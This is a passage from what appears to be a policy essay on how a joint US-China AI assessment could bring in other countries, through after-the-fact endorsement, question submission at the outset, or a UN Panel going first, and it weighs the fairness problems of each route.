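The two governments could approve their findings first and then invite other countries to endorse them, through the G20 or in separate statements. Cash and colleagues observed that people more readily trust information that others already trust, and few findings would attract more attention than one both rivals had accepted. Other countries could also adopt findings by reference, as Washington and Beijing would, accepting some and declining others.

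Countries that endorsed the assessment only after it was written would have no say in which questions it covered. If a country wanted to know how models behave in its own language and the assessment left that out, it could only decline to sign. A small government that relied on the United States or China for chips or aid might find it hard to refuse, so a long list of endorsements would not prove that the process had been fair.

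The nuclear glossary is a more encouraging precedent, though the five nuclear powers produced their own new glossary instead of signing the one American and Chinese scientists had written.

Like the Nebraska aquifer project, an AI assessment could open its process to outsiders at the start. Any country could submit questions and point to evidence before the writers began. If 40 countries sent three questions each, the writers would have 120 to sort and would have to publish their reasons for leaving most of them out. They would then draft without any government present and publish numbered findings. While Washington and Beijing prepared their responses to the findings, other countries could send their own, along with any evidence against a finding. These responses could not delay the two governments' approval, but the next edition would have to address them.

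That would largely resolve the complaint that the rivals had presented everyone with a finished text. It would not meet the demand for an equal say, because only two governments would decide which findings were jointly approved, and Finlay and Guterres would probably still prefer the UN Panel. The Panel could instead go first, with scientists from every region writing the findings and the two powers then responding. Other countries would then have a part in the text from the start, but Washington would have to accept findings from a body it voted against.
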